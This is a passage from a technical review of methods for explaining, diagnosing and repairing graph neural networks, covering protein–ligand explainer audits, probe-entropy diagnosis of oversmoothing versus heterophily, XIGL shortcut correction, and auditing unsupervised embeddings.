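An audit on real data was less conclusive. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, examined six GNNs that predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. Binding depends on how the two fit together, but a network could do fairly well by memorising which ligands tend to bind strongly. The researchers used GNNExplainer and EdgeSHAPer, which estimates Shapley values for edges, to find the 25 most important edges for each prediction.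 They then counted how many lay within the protein, within the ligand or between the two. The table gives the average percentages for two of the networks.

| Network | Explainer | Protein | Ligand | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | EdgeSHAPer | 6.9 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| GCN | GNNExplainer | 7.6 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| GC-GNN | EdgeSHAPer | 11.6 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| GC-GNN | GNNExplainer | 6.5 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

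Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that memorised ligands strongly influence the predictions, although some architectures rely more on interactions when binding is strong. How serious the problem appears depends on the explainer. For strongly binding pairs, EdgeSHAPer attributes 70.6% of the GCN's top edges to the ligand and 22.4% to interactions, while GNNExplainer gives 36.0% and 53.2%. A developer would conclude that the GCN mostly ignores the interaction if they used EdgeSHAPer, but that it mostly uses it if they used GNNExplainer. A more direct test would be to replace the protein, keep the ligand and check whether the prediction changes.

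### Locating a failure inside the network

A network can also fail because message passing destroys useful information. One cause is oversmoothing, where the embeddings of different nodes become too similar after too many layers of averaging. The other is heterophily, where connected nodes tend to have different labels, so even one layer of averaging can mix unlike nodes. Accuracy falls in both cases, but oversmoothing calls for fewer layers and heterophily for another way of combining neighbours.

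Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026), in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, presented a way to tell them apart at a conference in November. They freeze the trained network and fit a separate linear probe to the input and to each layer, using the labelled training nodes. At each layer, the probe gives a node the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ of belonging to each of the $C$ classes. Their normalised entropy is

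$$H = \frac{\sum_{c} p_c \log (1/p_c)}{\log C}$$

The normalized entropy of the probe's predicted class probabilities is 1 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when the probe is certain. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. If the average over the test nodes rises from one layer to the next, the class has become harder to predict from the embeddings.

Bao and colleagues compared entropy with Dirichlet energy, a common measure of how much the embeddings of connected nodes differ. They trained four-layer GCNs and GATs on 12 datasets, which gave 24 settings. The change in entropy from the input to the last layer had a correlation of −0.67 with the change in the probe's accuracy (95% interval −0.86 to −0.34). For Dirichlet energy, the correlation was −0.07, with an interval that included zero. The correlation was weak because Dirichlet energy fell sharply whether message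 passing raised accuracy, as on Cora, left it about the same, as on Amazon-Ratings, or lowered it, as on Roman-Empire.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because entropy and accuracy come from the same probe and Dirichlet energy doesn't use labels. A fairer comparison is with the group distance ratio, which uses labels to compare distances between classes with distances within them. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.62, and entropy's was −0.71. The intervals are wide enough that entropy's advantage could be due to chance.

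Bao and colleagues separated the two causes by generating graphs with different levels of homophily and training networks with 2 to 20 layers on them. When few neighbours shared a class, entropy rose after the first layer in all 80 runs, whatever the depth. When most neighbours shared a class, entropy fell in all 20 runs with two or four layers and began to rise in deeper networks. Diagnosing the cause therefore requires comparing a shallow network with a deep one. A rise at the first layer of the shallow network suggests harmful mixing, while a rise only in the deep network suggests excessive depth.

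The second fault may be misnamed. In the deep networks, entropy has already risen at the first layer, which has averaged the neighbours only once, as in a shallow network. Repeated averaging can't by itself explain that rise. The weights must differ, which suggests that deep networks are partly harder to train. Using fewer layers would help whether the cause is averaging or training.

Entropy measures a probe's confidence, so it can be low even when the probe is wrong. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47 whichever class is true. Bao and colleagues tested how closely each node's entropy followed the probe's lack of confidence in the true class from layer to layer. For four-layer GCNs, the correlation was 0.63 on average for the homophilous datasets but only 0.13 for the heterophilous ones. It was slightly negative on generated graphs with little homophily. On such graphs,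 entropy averaged over many nodes can still be useful, but it is a poor guide to which individual nodes have failed.

This method identifies the layer where a failure occurs, but not the edges or attributes involved. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates a tool that could complement it. A user selects a layer and some nodes, and the tool returns a subgraph that explains the result at that layer. The user then has to work out which layers or nodes are responsible for a wrong prediction.

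### Repairing a network through its explanations

Once someone has found a shortcut, the simplest repair is often to change the data. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* did this for the protein–ligand task and also used a new GNN. This kind of repair works only if the bias can be removed from the data.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, proposed correcting the explanations instead. Their method, XIGL, was published in August. It selects some training graphs and shows an expert which nodes the network relies on. The expert marks the nodes that it should rely on, and the network trains further with the loss

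$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s_j$ is the gradient for node $j$, and $e_j$ is 1 if the expert marked the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. Suppose two relevant nodes have gradients of 1 and 2, and a shortcut node has a gradient of 3. The penalty is 9/14, or 0.64. If the shortcut's gradient falls to 1, the penalty drops to 1/6. Dividing by the total prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking every gradient.

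Because corrections take an expert's time, XIGL is designed to choose graphs likely to reveal a shortcut. One strategy selects graphs whose explanations concentrate on the fewest nodes, on the theory that networks learn simple shortcuts quickly and rely on them heavily.

Younesian and colleagues tested XIGL on two datasets with planted shortcuts. In ER-color, the class depends on which of two motifs a random graph contains, but the training graphs also have purple nodes in one class and cyan nodes in the other. In CPatchMNIST, a digit's graph has corner patches whose colour corresponds to the digit in training but is random in testing. The table gives accuracy (%) on test graphs where the shortcut no longer works. "Some" means 110 corrected graphs for ER-color and 510 for CPatchMNIST, less than 20% of the training data.

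| Dataset | Network | No corrections | All corrected | Some, chosen at random | Some, most concentrated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-color | GCN | 60.4 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| ER-color | GIN | 52.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| ER-color | GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| ER-color | GAT | 50.9 | 74.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| CPatchMNIST | GCN | 26.3 | 30.6 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| CPatchMNIST | GIN | 0.2 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
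| CPatchMNIST | GraphSAGE | 31.5 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| CPatchMNIST | GAT | 22.6 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

Correcting every explanation raised average accuracy in seven of eight cases. On ER-color, where guessing gives 50%, the results varied by about 20 points between runs, so the repair probably worked in some runs and failed in others. On CPatchMNIST, even the corrected networks misclassified about two thirds of the digits. GIN's 0.2% accuracy is odd, because a network that followed random colours should be right about 10% of the time.

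The savings from choosing graphs carefully are doubtful. Selecting the graphs with the most concentrated explanations beat random selection in only four of eight cases. Random selection did best for GIN on CPatchMNIST, although Younesian and colleagues write that strategies based on explanations consistently did best on that dataset.

The corrections came from the datasets' known answers, and the paper reports no human participants. Its measure of annotation effort therefore counts graphs and doesn't include anyone's time or mistakes. Younesian and colleagues note that an expert only needs to know which nodes are clearly wrong to rely on, not the true cause. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) gives an example of such feedback, in which a medical expert notices an absurd chemical bond in the explanation for a drug and tells the developers. An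 expert who misses a shortcut because it looks plausible would teach the network to keep it.

A lower penalty doesn't prove that the repair worked. Gradients can be near zero for an input that the network still uses, and if the explanation was unfaithful, correcting it may not change which inputs the network relies on. Accuracy on graphs without the shortcut is therefore a better test of the repair.

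### What an audit of an unsupervised embedding would need

All these tests depend on labels. BAGEL starts from misclassified nodes, *GRAFT* explains class scores, the probes of Bao and colleagues learn from labelled nodes, and XIGL's loss includes a classification term. The nearest model for an audit without labels comes from images. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, which learned to embed medical images without diagnostic labels. They explained the dot product of two images' embeddings with a method called BiLRP:

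$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(z_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(z_k(x')\big)$$

LRP traces each coordinate $z_k$ of the two embeddings back through the network and gives each input a score. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every input score of one image is multiplied by every input score of the other. The result shows which pairs of inputs make the images similar. In a citation graph, such a pair might be the word "protein" in one paper and the same word in another.

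For X-rays of COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on the images. Nobody had planted this fault, and finding it required no labels for a downstream task. The fault harmed a classifier trained on the embeddings, which was 88.6% accurate overall but flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it in the more varied of its two data sources.

Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired an embedding model. CLIP, a general image model, relied on text too, and adding a logo to every image lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on it from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%. Repairing the embedding model can benefit every application that uses its embeddings. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the approach to extend easily to other data, since LRP already exists for GNNs. That may be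 optimistic, because a person can easily recognise printed text in an X-ray, while an unexpected pair of edges looks much like any other.

An audit of a graph embedding should start from what people use the embedding for, such as measuring the similarity of two nodes or finding a node's nearest neighbours. To test whether an explainer can detect a fault in the embedding, one could plant an attribute without regard to class, for example by giving it to a random half of the nodes. Such an attribute helps to tell nodes apart, so contrastive training encourages the network to use it if it survives the alterations made to the graph during training. Random assignment also prevents the network from reconstructing the attribute from the edges.

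The next step is to confirm that the network uses the planted attribute. With the weights frozen, one would flip the attribute for each node in turn and average the cosine distance between the node's embeddings before and after the flip. If the average is no larger than for an ordinary word, the network hasn't learned to rely on the attribute, and the explainer shouldn't rank it highly. Scafarto and colleagues did part of this when they mixed random attributes into Mutag, but they checked only whether INGENIOUS gave those attributes low weights.

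A second network would show whether the explainer responds to the network or only to the data. One could train this network on the same graph but reshuffle the planted attribute among the nodes at every step, so that the attribute is useless for matching two views of a node. One would then run the explainer on both networks with the same input graph. An explainer that ranks the attribute first for both is no better than a frequency count. To test whether people can use the explanations, one could ask someone who doesn't know about the planted attribute to examine both networks and say which has a fault.

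On real data, deciding what counts as a fault may be the hardest part. A truck classifier shouldn't depend on logos, but an embedding has no single task that would rule an input out. Kauffmann and colleagues found that several image models ignored the fish in a photograph and responded to the person holding it, but they point out that detecting people may be useful for many other tasks. The developers of an embedding would therefore have to state which inputs it should ignore, or test it on a sample of the tasks they expect. Testing requires some labeled examples, including some in which the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer.

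One repair could adapt XIGL by replacing the class score with the similarity of two nodes. An expert would mark the inputs that shouldn't make the nodes similar, and further training would penalise their gradients. It may be simpler to randomly change the suspect attribute in one view of each node during training, so that the network can no longer rely on it to match the two views. Repeating the flip test would show whether the network has stopped using the attribute itself, but not whether it has switched to edges that carry the same information, so the audit should also change those edges and measure how far the embeddings move.
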